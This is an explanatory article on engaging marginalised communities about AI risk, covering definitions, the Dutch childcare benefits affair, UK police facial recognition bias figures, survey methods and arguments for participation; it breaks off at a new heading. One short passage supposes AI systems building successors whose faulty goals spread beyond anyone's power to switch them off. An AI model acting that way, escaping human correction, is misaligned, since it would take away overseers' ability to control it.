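# Engaging marginalised communities on AI risk: educational materials, participatory methods and evidence

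## Marginalised communities, AI risk and engagement: what the words mean

Engaging marginalised communities on AI risk means explaining the dangers of artificial intelligence to people who tend to be left out of public life, and giving them some part in decisions about the technology. University researchers, charities and community groups do this work in settings ranging from talks in community centres to assemblies whose members are chosen by lot. The field is young and takes its vocabulary from political theory, town planning, adult education and research on the public's relationship with science. People still use several of its main terms in different ways.

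### Marginalised and minoritised

A marginalised community is a group that society underserves or excludes, leaving it with less say over decisions that affect it. Poverty, disability, race or migration status can put a group in that position. So can digital exclusion, which means lacking the devices, connection, money or skills to use the internet.

*Social marginalization* (Fluit, Cortés-García and von Soest, 2024) reviewed 1,121 papers from fifty years of research and found no common definition of marginalisation. This is partly because disciplines use the word for different purposes, as *The Place of Marginalization in Bioethics* (Langmann and Wild, 2026) shows by comparing the main definitions. The political theorist Iris Marion Young defined marginalisation as a form of oppression in which society expels a whole category of people from useful participation and so exposes them to severe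 material want. Hall and colleagues, writing for nurses, described a process that pushes people to the edge because of their identities, associations, experiences and environment. Fluit and colleagues proposed a two-part definition that combines a context-dependent process of "othering" with the disadvantage people experience as a result. These definitions cover different people. A well-paid engineer whose colleagues shun him for being gay probably falls outside Young's definition, since he still has useful work, but could fall within the other two. Anyone deciding whom to invite to a workshop also has to choose between these definitions, and usually does so without noticing.

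These accounts all treat marginalisation as something a society does rather than a trait of a group. For the same reason, many researchers avoid the word "vulnerable". *A Systematic Review and Thematic Analysis of Community-Collaborative Approaches to Computing Research* (2022) prefers "marginalized" because it attributes the failing to society, but concedes that it is awkward for outsiders to label a community at all.

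A "minoritised" group is one that institutions have pushed into a weaker position, whatever its size. *Recommendations for Diversifying Racial and Ethnic Representation in Autism Intervention Research* uses the word because non-white Americans will soon no longer be a minority of the US population but remain underrepresented in its institutions, including in research.

Both words can lead people to treat very different groups as one. *Cruising Queer HCI on the DL* (2024), a review of research on LGBTQ+ people and computing, found researchers doing this and suggested they instead assume that all marginalised people are different until someone shows otherwise.

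### How disadvantages combine

People within a group also differ, because most belong to several groups at once. Intersectionality is the idea that disadvantages can combine into something that none of them would produce alone. The legal scholar Crenshaw (1989) introduced the term in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, drawing on American employment cases. In one, five Black women sued General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and in a later recession it laid off workers by seniority, so every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had employed women for years, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim, recommended merging it with another case against the company, and would not let the women combine their race and sex claims. Crenshaw compared their position to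 standing at a crossroads where cars may come from either road or both, and the skid marks do not always show which car caused the injury.

A recent dispute concerns an AI system that may have disadvantaged someone on two grounds at once. D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman, worked five tax seasons for the software company Intuit and applied in 2024 for promotion to manager. According to the *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) that the ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, filed on her behalf, Intuit required her to take an automated video interview on HireVue's platform. She asked for human captioning. Intuit told her to switch on the platform's subtitles, but there were none when the interview began. Intuit rejected her in August, and she later received feedback advising her to "practice active listening". The complaint argues that speech recognition makes far more errors with deaf speakers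 and also does worse with speakers of Indigenous English, and that D.K. probably scored lower because she belongs to both groups.

Both companies reject these allegations. HireVue's chief executive told the trade publication HR Dive that Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment, and Intuit said that it gives all candidates reasonable accommodations. If HireVue is right, the allegation about automated scoring fails, but the one about missing captions remains. So does an allegation about an earlier episode. The ACLU alleges that Intuit's own software misheard D.K.'s accent and marked her down for straying from a telephone script she was following, which led to her being reassigned to text chat. The evidence on race is weaker, because the complaint cites research on Indigenous speakers in general but nothing on how any system handled D.K.'s dialect. Still, the case shows how testing could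 miss a combined disadvantage. A company might test its software on white deaf speakers and on hearing Indigenous speakers, but never on deaf Indigenous speakers.

### What "AI risk" covers

In late 2026, the strongest AI systems carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and AI companies delegate a growing share of AI research to them. The methods for keeping such systems under control are imperfect.

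Present harms are damage from systems already in use. In May 2021 Mary Louis, a 54-year-old Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat and was turned down because of a score from SafeRent, which sells tenant-screening software. The National Consumer Law Center (2022), an American legal advocacy group, says the score counted debts unrelated to renting and ignored a housing voucher that would have covered nearly 70% of her rent. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that SafeRent later settled a class action for over $2.2 million and agreed to withdraw parts of its product, without admitting fault.

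Louis could be harmed without anyone at SafeRent intending it, but in deliberate misuse someone means to cause harm. For example, a fraudster copies a grandson's voice from a short recording, phones the grandmother and asks for money. This kind of fraud already happens, but misuse can also be far more serious. Some people might want an AI system's help in making a biological weapon.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The example now under discussion is AI that builds AI. If systems design their successors faster than people can check the work, a fault in their goals could pass to successors that nobody can switch off. Unlike the harm to Louis, this has not happened, so there is no claimant to describe it. That difference affects nearly every aspect of how to teach the risk, and whether people believe it.

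### Four things "engagement" can mean

A council, a charity and an AI company may all report that they have "engaged" a community on AI, even though they have done quite different things.

Informing people means giving them knowledge. Latham and Crockett (2024), in *Towards trustworthy AI*, describe a Community AI Roadshow in Britain that explained what AI is, how organisations use personal data in decisions, and what rights people have to question those decisions. Persuading people means trying to bring about a particular belief or action, such as trusting a health service's new system or signing a petition against it. The two can be hard to separate. The roadshow gave people information, but its stated purpose was to help build citizens' trust in AI. If a visitor learned how a system works and trusted it less, the session would have succeeded in informing them but failed to build trust.

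In a consultation, the organisers ask people for their views but keep the decision to themselves. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) describes consulted people as speaking on topics that someone else has already chosen. When decisions are shared, participants help set the topics and have real control over the outcome. The framework lists citizens' assemblies as one way to share decisions, but if a minister may ignore an assembly's recommendations, its members have no more power than people who are consulted.

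### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known tool for telling these apart is a ladder of public participation published in 1969 by Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning. Its eight rungs are ordered by how much power citizens hold. She classed the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as non-participation because their purpose is to educate or "cure" the public. She classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism because citizens hear and are heard but have no assurance that anything will change. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

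The Community AI Roadshow belongs on the third rung, informing. That rung is low, but the ladder measures only power, so a low place is not a criticism. People who have never heard that software can decide a claim may need information before a share in the decision is much use to them.

D.K.'s experience is an example of placation, a middle rung on Arnstein's ladder, where people are included and heard but those in charge remain free to do nothing. According to the ACLU, she sat on Intuit's Accessibility Team and warned its chair, a year before her own interview, that HireVue's platform might shut out disabled applicants. The chair promised to look into it, but D.K. never heard of any action. Most AI practice is at about this level or lower. *The Right to AI* (2025) places it at informing or consultation "at best", and *The urban right to AI* (2026) counts user surveys, one-off consultations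 and transparency reports as tokenism when they come without enforceable rights of influence. When organisers present such an exercise as a shared decision, critics call it participation-washing.

A small project at a Californian high school where 98% of students identify as Latinx is an example of a high rung. In *Emergent Technology, Emergent Critique*, Ojeda-Ramirez, Durall Gazulla and Peppler (2026) paired three students with three teachers for five weekly 90-minute sessions. Each pair designed a teaching unit on how a class would use and question generative AI (systems that produce text or images). One student, Violeta, argued that a restaurant should keep chatbots to jobs such as customer service, because "it's all about the people that make it", and the unit followed her reasoning. This looks like partnership, the sixth rung, but probably no higher. Each teacher arrived with a plan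 for bringing the tools into lessons, so the students negotiated how the tools would be used, and whether to use AI at all seems to have been largely settled. A board of citizens with authority over a dataset and what gets built from it, the sort of arrangement *Going public* (2023) describes, would be nearer the top.

### The deficit model

For years, the standard response to public unease about science was to give people the facts. This response assumed that people objected because they lacked knowledge and would stop objecting once they had it, an assumption critics named the deficit model.

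The evidence gave this assumption little support. Surveys found only a loose link between how much people knew about science and how favourably they viewed it, and some of the firmest opponents of contested technologies were well informed. The example scholars of the subject cite most often is that of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills there, and the government restricted sales of sheep. Officials expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted more than twenty years. The scientists had relied on what they knew of clay soils, which lock caesium in, but the hills were acid peat, where the grass kept absorbing it. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that their distrust owed little to ignorance. The experts had not asked them about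 the ground or how the sheep grazed it, both of which the farmers knew well.

By 2000, after the "mad cow" crisis had discredited the British government's assurances that beef was safe, a House of Lords committee was calling for dialogue with the public instead of one-way instruction. In a dialogue, the experts may also find that they have missed something. D.K., for example, knew that the script-checking software was mishearing her, which her employer would not have learned from an introductory talk on speech recognition.

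Facts still matter, because someone who does not know that an algorithm scored her cannot challenge the score. People who warn about a technology can also rely on the deficit model, as its promoters do. A campaigner who thinks that people are calm about extinction from AI merely because nobody has explained the argument to them is making the same assumption, but expects more information to increase concern rather than reduce it.

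### AI literacy and critical AI literacy

AI literacy means knowing enough about AI to recognise it, use it and judge its output. Critical AI literacy also means asking who builds a system, who benefits, who is harmed and whether the system should exist.

Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, argue that most teaching about AI trains people to be careful consumers of it but not to take part in its governance. They looked at four published frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD, and found that none gives serious attention to taking part in governance. They compare this approach to what the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire called the "banking" model, in which teachers deposit knowledge in passive students. The finding is useful, but their explanation is weaker. They suggest that the gap serves the institutions that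 write the curricula, which they say are "typically" the ones that make AI, but none of the four frameworks comes from an organisation that is chiefly an AI developer.

Researchers use the word "critical" in different ways. Lee and Yu (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, use it for the narrower skill of judging a chatbot's answers. They studied 44 university students and found eight standards that the students applied, including accuracy, practicality and bias. Their software asked each student to "accept" or "adapt" a suggestion, with no option to reject it. Ojeda-Ramirez and colleagues use a broader sense that starts with questioning what people take for granted about AI, moves on to other viewpoints and the politics of a system, and ends with taking action.

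Suppose a benefits office runs 10,000 welfare claims through a tool that flags likely fraud, and holds payment on every flagged claim. Of the 200 fraudulent claims, the tool catches 160. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 honest claims, or 490. The office therefore holds 650 payments, about three-quarters of them for honest claimants. A claimant with AI literacy can recognise that software produced the flag, understand that the flag is a statistical guess and more likely wrong than right, and ask for a person to look at the file.

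A claimant with critical AI literacy also asks why the office bought a tool to look for overpayment rather than one to find people missing out on money they are owed. She asks where the tool's records came from. If inspectors spent the past decade visiting two poor estates, most of the known fraud will come from those estates, and the tool will learn to flag their addresses. She asks who goes without rent money while the 490 wait. A more accurate tool would leave fewer people waiting, but she might still conclude that the office should not withhold anyone's income based on a guess.

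## Who is exposed to AI harms, and what they already think

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a system similar to that of the fictional benefits office in the last example. From 2013 it scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate, using what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the risk classification model. The score helped decide which parents a civil servant would look into. The authority drew up the criteria itself. It treated dual nationality and low income as big warning signs, according to a Politico article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that Amnesty's researchers also found a yes/no field for Dutch citizenship, which they say gave non-Dutch applicants higher scores.

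The worst damage came when the authority then penalised families on mere suspicion of fraud, a practice reported in Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes how the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly from low-income families and disproportionately from ethnic minorities. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

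The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed every childcare benefit application from 2014 and 2018. Parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face checks or enforcement, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). The authority's own rules created at least some of this gap, because low income and nationality were among the selection criteria. The gap alone doesn't prove that the model discriminated, since the two groups might have differed in income or claim size.

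The model can't account for all the harm, though. Chermaine Leysner, one of the victims, received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008. The system launched a year after that letter, so something else must have prompted it. The affair is as much about an office that punished people before it had evidence as it is about the racist algorithm that people often focus on. Suppose such an office checks 5% of one group and 10% of another, and wrongly accuses a fifth of the people it checks. Then 1% of the first group and 2% of the second face a false accusation. Taking nationality out of the model might bring both figures to 1%, while requiring proof before accusing anyone could bring both close to zero.

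In May 2026, NL Times reported that a Dutch commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### Police facial recognition

Concern about facial recognition and race goes back to *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misjudged up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The study prompted NIST, the US standards institute, to start testing for demographic differences in late 2019, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from working out who they are, and the software has changed a great deal since. But Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders,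 persistent demographic disparities*, describes the gaps as persistent in NIST's September 2026 results.

British police use facial recognition mainly in two ways. In a retrospective search, an officer submits a photograph of an unknown suspect, and software compares it with more than 19 million custody photographs, taken after arrests. The software scores each one for similarity and lists the people whose scores meet a threshold. If the suspect isn't in the database, everyone on the list is a false positive, an innocent person whom an officer may then investigate.

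The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the most detailed official figures on the retrospective software. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, reused existing pictures of 401 volunteers, most from acting agencies, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. The table shows the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database, and the share that produced a false positive when they were not.

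| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The white figure at the 0.80 threshold probably comes from a single false match, because its standard error is as large as the figure itself. Any multiple based on it, such as "a hundred times as often", is therefore unreliable. The gap is still statistically significant, since a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests if the groups had equal error rates. The rate for Black men at the same threshold was only 0.4%, so nearly all the false positives in the Black group came from searches for women, which is the kind of combined disadvantage that Crenshaw described.

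A high enough threshold removes the false positives and therefore the gap, but the software then misses more of the people it should find. Documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. The share of searches that returned any potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, heard about the bias only in late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

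It is hard to say how many genuine leads the police lost. In the laboratory, the system still found 92% of the people it should have at the strictest threshold in the table, which suggests that many of the lost leads were false. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly good, while stills from security cameras are often poor and score lower, so some of the lost leads were probably genuine. The people who chose the threshold were not the ones who would be wrongly matched. A chief constable sets the threshold for every force, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

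The Home Office's main defence is that trained officers review every result. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of south Asian heritage, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. They held him for almost ten hours. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that Choudhury thought the man on camera looked about ten years younger and had no beard. Thames Valley Police told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the technology, but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying that officers had compared the images themselves. If they did, their review failed to prevent his arrest.

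Choudhury was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him once before, in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. People who are more likely to be arrested are therefore more likely to be falsely matched, even if the software is perfectly fair. The laboratory also said that the mix of people whose photographs police submit can affect who ends up on the lists more than the algorithm's bias does.

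The most recent official account is a police inspectorate report from November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, the inspectors found that the facial recognition algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match is a lead rather than evidence, and forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

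The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested replacement software on the same volunteers' photographs and found no errors for any group across a range of thresholds. This is a large improvement, but the photographs were good, so the result doesn't show how well the software handles blurred ones. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also promises an independent watchdog.

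The evidence is more mixed for the other main use, live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. When Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police cameras in Essex, the system correctly identified Black participants significantly more often than others, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. This higher accuracy means that a wanted Black person is more likely to be caught than a wanted white person. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that the National Physical Laboratory tested the same system and found no statistically significant differences at two of the thresholds it examined.

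The Cambridge test provided weak evidence of disproportionate false identification, although Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says neither study found any. The test produced only six false matches, but four were of Black people, who made up a quarter of the sample. If errors fell at random, at least four of the six would be of Black people about 4% of the time. If only three had been of Black people, the equivalent figure would be 17%. Essex resumed using the system in April 2026.

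### How to survey small groups

The people most exposed to AI systems are usually a small part of any opinion poll. The survey *How do people feel about AI?* tried to correct this. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned with data and society, ran it with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Between 25 October and 24 November 2024, they questioned 3,513 UK adults from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random.

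About 4% of people in England and Wales are Black, so an ordinary survey of 1,000 people would include around 40 Black respondents. If 57% of them said they were worried, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 42% to 72%. To reduce this error, the institutes oversampled Black and Asian people, people on low incomes and people with few digital skills, which means they recruited more of each group than its share of the population. They reached 433 Asian respondents and 198 Black respondents, which cuts the margin for Black respondents to about seven points.

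Oversampling distorts the national figure unless researchers weight the answers. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a country and 60% of its members are worried, compared with 40% of everyone else. The true national figure is 42%. If researchers survey 1,000 people, including 300 from the group, they would find 180 worried people in the group and 280 among the other 700, or 46% overall. They can correct this by giving each answer from the group a weight of one-third and every other answer a weight of nine-sevenths. The weighted count is then 60 plus 360 worried people out of 1,000, or 42%. They can still use all 300 interviews to report on the group alone.

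### Who worries, and about what

Concern about police facial recognition tends to be higher among groups more exposed to its harms. In one survey, 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents were concerned, compared with 39% of the public. More than 60% of each group feared false accusations, compared with 54% overall, though the survey report's summary and main text give slightly different figures for the two groups. Yet 91% of the public saw the technology as beneficial, so many people who were concerned about it also saw benefits.

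Welfare is different because only 18% of respondents had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits, while 93% had heard of driverless cars. Concern about the welfare use was 59%, up from 44% in the institutes' 2022/23 survey, and was 71% among Black respondents. Since most respondents had never heard of this use, the 59% is mostly a first reaction to a short description. The institutes treat the comparison between surveys as only indicative, because the two surveys questioned different people and the first left out Northern Ireland.

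To combine hopes and fears, the researchers calculated a net benefit score by subtracting how concerning a person finds a technology from how beneficial they think it is. Suppose both answers run from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("very"). Someone who finds benefits software slightly useful (1) and very worrying (3) scores −2, and someone who finds it very useful (3) and fairly worrying (2) scores +1. Their average is −0.5, so concern outweighs benefit. The actual averages ranged from 1.34 for detecting cancer risk in scans to below −0.56 for the least popular use, driverless cars. Police facial recognition scored 1.17. A weakness of the score is that someone who is both very hopeful and very worried gets zero, as does someone who doesn't care.

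Of the disadvantages the survey measured, low income was the most consistently linked to less positive views. People on low incomes had lower net benefit scores for most of the technologies, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, education, ethnicity and digital skills. Black respondents also tended to report more concern than benefit for most uses, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the other characteristics. Men were more positive than women about nearly everything. Graduates were less positive than non-graduates about most uses, which does not fit the deficit model well. However, people who had already heard of a technology were generally more positive about it, perhaps because knowledge reassures people, or because people who like technology hear about more of it.

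Disadvantaged groups are not more pessimistic about every use of AI. Among both Black and Asian respondents, 80% saw chatbots such as ChatGPT as beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. Both groups were also more hopeful than average about driverless cars, robotic carers and mental health chatbots. The institutes' press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), described underrepresented groups as more concerned and less likely to see benefits, which is wrong about these two groups' views of chatbots. Black and Asian respondents seem to worry about police use of AI and, for Black respondents, its use by the benefits office, rather than AI in general. Facilitators who open a workshop by assuming that participants fear AI could easily be wrong.

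People with few digital skills show a third pattern. Only 41% of them thought chatbots beneficial, but they were also less concerned about them than average (38%, compared with 47%). This looks more like detachment than hope or fear. However, 69% of them were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect them, compared with 63% of the public and 68% of people on low incomes.

What people report encountering online varies by age and sex. Among respondents aged 18 to 24, 85% reported seeing deepfakes and 81% reported seeing false information. Men reported more of these harms than women, but this may not mean women are safer, since some women avoid harm by posting less. At least a fifth of respondents could not tell whether the content they encountered was AI-generated, so these figures include suspected as well as actual exposure.

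Half the public felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, and just over a quarter felt that they did. Among people aged 65 to 74, 57% felt unrepresented, compared with 40% of the youngest adults. A way to appeal against AI decisions would have helped the Dutch parents, and 65% of the public said it would make them more comfortable.

None of the eight technologies in the survey involves catastrophic risk, so it doesn't measure whether low-income or minoritised groups worry about losing control of AI. On the closest question, 88% thought it important that government or regulators have the power to stop an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm to the public.

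### Whom the surveys miss

The institutes assessed nine survey companies and chose the one best able to reach minoritised groups, but its panel had only 353 Black members. The researchers invited all of them and got 198 replies, well short of their target of 380.

Weighting can make 198 people count for the right share of the country, but it can't remove any differences between them and the people who never joined the panel. The categories are also broad. "Asian" puts Bangladeshi, Pakistani and Chinese respondents together, although their experience of the police or the benefits system may have little in common. The researchers did not analyse how disadvantages combine, partly because the groups would have been too small, and their published models leave out disability, so a deaf Indigenous woman like D.K. would be hard to find in this data.

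Digital exclusion is the hardest problem, because 94% of respondents answered online. The researchers interviewed 222 people by telephone, about two-thirds of whom had low digital skills, so the calls reached people whom a web form would have missed. But the panel held little information about who could afford a connection or use one well, and the institutes think their sample still has too few people with low digital skills. If people who did not take part are even less comfortable with automated decisions than those who did, 69% is an underestimate.

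This survey was more careful than many cheaper polls, which use opt-in online panels whose members sign themselves up, often for small payments. These panels cannot reach people who are offline. Weighting by age and region doesn't reveal the gap, because the answers of a 70-year-old who fills in web surveys for vouchers are used to represent a 70-year-old who has never used a computer. Panels that recruit through home addresses miss people who sleep rough or live in hostels, prisons and immigration detention. Interviews in a single language leave out those who don't speak it. Many of the people these methods miss depend on the state for money or housing, or have regular contact with the police, so they are among those most likely to encounter the systems that the surveys ask about.

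## Why engage marginalised communities, and the objections

The people whom surveys miss are also hard to reach in other ways, so organisers need a reason to make the effort. Supporters of engagement usually rely on one or more of these premises:

1. People harmed by an AI system notice failures that its designers miss.
2. People affected by a decision should have a say in it.
3. People who know their rights can contest decisions about them.
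4. Governments make rules in response to public demand, and unheard groups generate little of it.

These premises call for different kinds of engagement. An organiser who accepts only the premise about rights could teach people how to appeal without asking what they think, but one who accepts the premise about having a say must give them some influence.

### What harmed people know

The argument from knowledge draws on standpoint theory, which feminist scholars developed in the 1970s from a Marxist idea that workers are better placed than owners to understand capitalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* gives the example of two people approaching a building. One sees an entrance, while the other, who uses a wheelchair, sees stairs and no ramp. The philosopher Sandra Harding argued that research should start from lives like the wheelchair user's, because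 this gives a less distorted picture of everyone's lives. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described Black women academics as "outsiders within", who know how a university works but can see assumptions their colleagues take for granted.

Harding thought that groups had to achieve this advantage through shared political struggle. She called the result a standpoint and distinguished it from a perspective, which anyone has. Someone who has been refused a benefit has a perspective. If she meets ten others refused for the same reason, and together they work out what it is and fight it, they are closer to having a standpoint. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) applies the theory to AI and limits the advantage to certain subjects, chiefly a group's own social circumstances.

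*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) offers some of the most detailed evidence. It examines an American county that uses software to rank homeless people for scarce housing. The software uses government records to predict whether an applicant who remains homeless will, within a year, visit an emergency room more than four times, have a publicly funded stay in a mental health ward, or spend time in jail. It turns these three predictions into a score from 1 to 10, which determines the applicant's place on the waiting list. The researchers interviewed 12 people who were or had been homeless, four county workers and five staff of non-profit services.

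One formerly homeless man had gone to hospital in pain and left after staff searched him three times. Someone who avoids hospitals for this reason leaves few medical records, so their score could understate their need. A county worker described a similar problem. If a person who used to visit the emergency room every week moves into a tent and stops going, the records show fewer visits even though their health has probably got worse.

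These faults are specific and plausible, but county workers and service staff found many of them, so close contact with the problem may matter as much as belonging to the group. The researchers also did not test whether acting on the criticisms would get housing to people in greater need.

Designers can't just guess what affected people think. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, people who don't receive welfare overestimate how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when rewarded for accurate guesses.

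On the other hand, some failures can't be detected from one person's experience. Amsterdam piloted software called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city revised the software after tests showed bias, then scrapped it after finding bias against women and others in the live pilot. A woman whom the software flagged might know that she had done nothing wrong, but she couldn't know that it was treating women differently from men without counts for both groups. People with lived experience can still help decide what to count, and *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* recommends involving them in designing evaluations and interpreting the results.

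The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, which the philosopher Olúfémi Táíwò discusses in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, shows the two kinds of knowledge working together. Within a month of the city changing its water source in April 2014, residents reported that the water was discoloured and smelled alarming. The state environment agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that it was safe. Residents needed laboratory evidence to prove the problem, so they collected samples and worked with outside scientists, who showed that the agency's report on lead was fraudulent.

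### Who should have a say

The premise about fairness is called the affected-interests principle, or the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim of Roman law that what touches everyone must have everyone's approval. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion available, but he immediately raised doubts. He asked whether Latin Americans should vote in American elections, since decisions in Washington affect them, and whether people who are more affected should get more of a say.

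Suppose a county has 500,000 voters, 2,000 of them homeless, and holds a vote on its housing software. Homeless people have 0.4% of the vote if every vote counts equally, and about 29% if each of theirs counts 100 times. Angell and Huseby argue in *The All Affected Principle* that supporters of the principle should favour a form of proportional weighting. But somebody has to choose the weight, and that choice could decide the result.

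A deeper objection is that being affected by a decision may not give anyone a right to take part in it. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* considers five possible reasons for such a right, including self-government and the protection of people's interests, and finds all of them deficient. A good lawyer, for example, might protect a homeless applicant's interests better than one vote among 500,000 would.

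The main rival principle gives people a vote on the laws they are subject to. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) try to reconstruct its most credible version in *Enfranchising all subjected*. The principle would exclude some people whom AI harms. Mary Louis, who was refused a flat because of a tenant-screening score, could vote on the laws that govern the screening company but would have no claim to a say in how the company scored her.

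Fung and Gray also describe a more modest use of the affected-interests principle, as a "tripwire". If a decision harms someone's important interests and she has no way to influence it, that is a reason to investigate. The county's housing software would meet this test. Staff of non-profit services told Kuo and colleagues that they used to discuss the old assessment questionnaire with the county at least once a year, and lost that opportunity when the software replaced the questionnaire. This version of the principle is hard to reject, but it doesn't specify how much influence people should have.

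### Whether knowing your rights helps

Knowing what to ask for is of limited use if nobody responds. One woman in the housing study learned how the software used her records and decided to send the county newer medical documents, but she had already tried to update her information by phone and couldn't reach anyone.

Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Half of them know they can appeal, a fifth of those do so, and 60% of the appeals succeed, which corrects 60 mistakes. Telling everyone they can appeal would raise this to 120 if the other rates stayed the same. Halving the office's errors would prevent 500 of the mistakes.

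The county's vacant homes can serve fewer than half of the people who need one, so if the woman's new documents raise her score, somebody else may wait longer, even if the ranking becomes more accurate. Another participant said they got housing because they were "a really good test taker" on the alternative questionnaire. A workshop on how the scoring works could therefore move its participants ahead of people who never heard about it and may be worse off. Benefits that go to everyone who qualifies, such as the Dutch childcare allowance, don't have this problem.

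### Whether rules follow demand

The political premise is plausible for AI partly because so many of its uses are little known. For example, few respondents to the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey had heard of AI being used in welfare decisions, and people who don't know about a system can't ask anyone to regulate it.

But public demand doesn't guarantee a response. Flint's residents campaigned for years and at first got platitudes and mockery from those in power, before winning new pipes and a $600 million settlement. A framework for ethical AI from the Social Science Research Council warns that communities can report harm clearly and responsibly and still be ignored, because change depends on whether institutions believe them. Public demand is also one influence among several. Amsterdam, for example, dropped Smart Check after its own pilot went badly. The argument therefore supports helping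 people to organise more than it supports just informing them.

### The cost of taking part

Participation takes time from people who may have little to spare. Kuo and colleagues paid each participant $60 for a session that averaged 108 minutes, or about $33 an hour, and let homeless participants choose to meet in person, by video or by phone.

Taking part can also be risky, since a homeless person who criticises the county's software may depend on the county for a home. The researchers met people individually, explained that they worked independently of the county, and removed names before showing one participant's comments to another. They also used a fictional character so that people could discuss homelessness without describing their own lives. These precautions were sensible, but the researchers recruited homeless participants through county workers and service staff, so some of those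 workers and staff probably knew who took part.

Asking people fewer questions can also have drawbacks. The county's old questionnaire asked applicants whether they had exchanged sex for money, and officials worried that such questions would retraumatise them. Switching to software spared most applicants these questions but also ended the regular discussions about what the county should take into account.

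In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) argues that broad participation in AI governance uses so many resources that it causes injustices of its own. He also argues that it duplicates existing institutions, which he would rather make more democratic. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply that several common arguments of this kind are misconceptions, but they accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

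The case for new forms of participation depends largely on whether existing institutions would find out about problems without them. In the housing case, the county could have found out but didn't. It already held feedback sessions about its services, but these usually didn't cover anything officials considered too technical. Himmelreich's approach might have worked there with little extra effort if officials had put the software on the agenda.

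### No community has one voice

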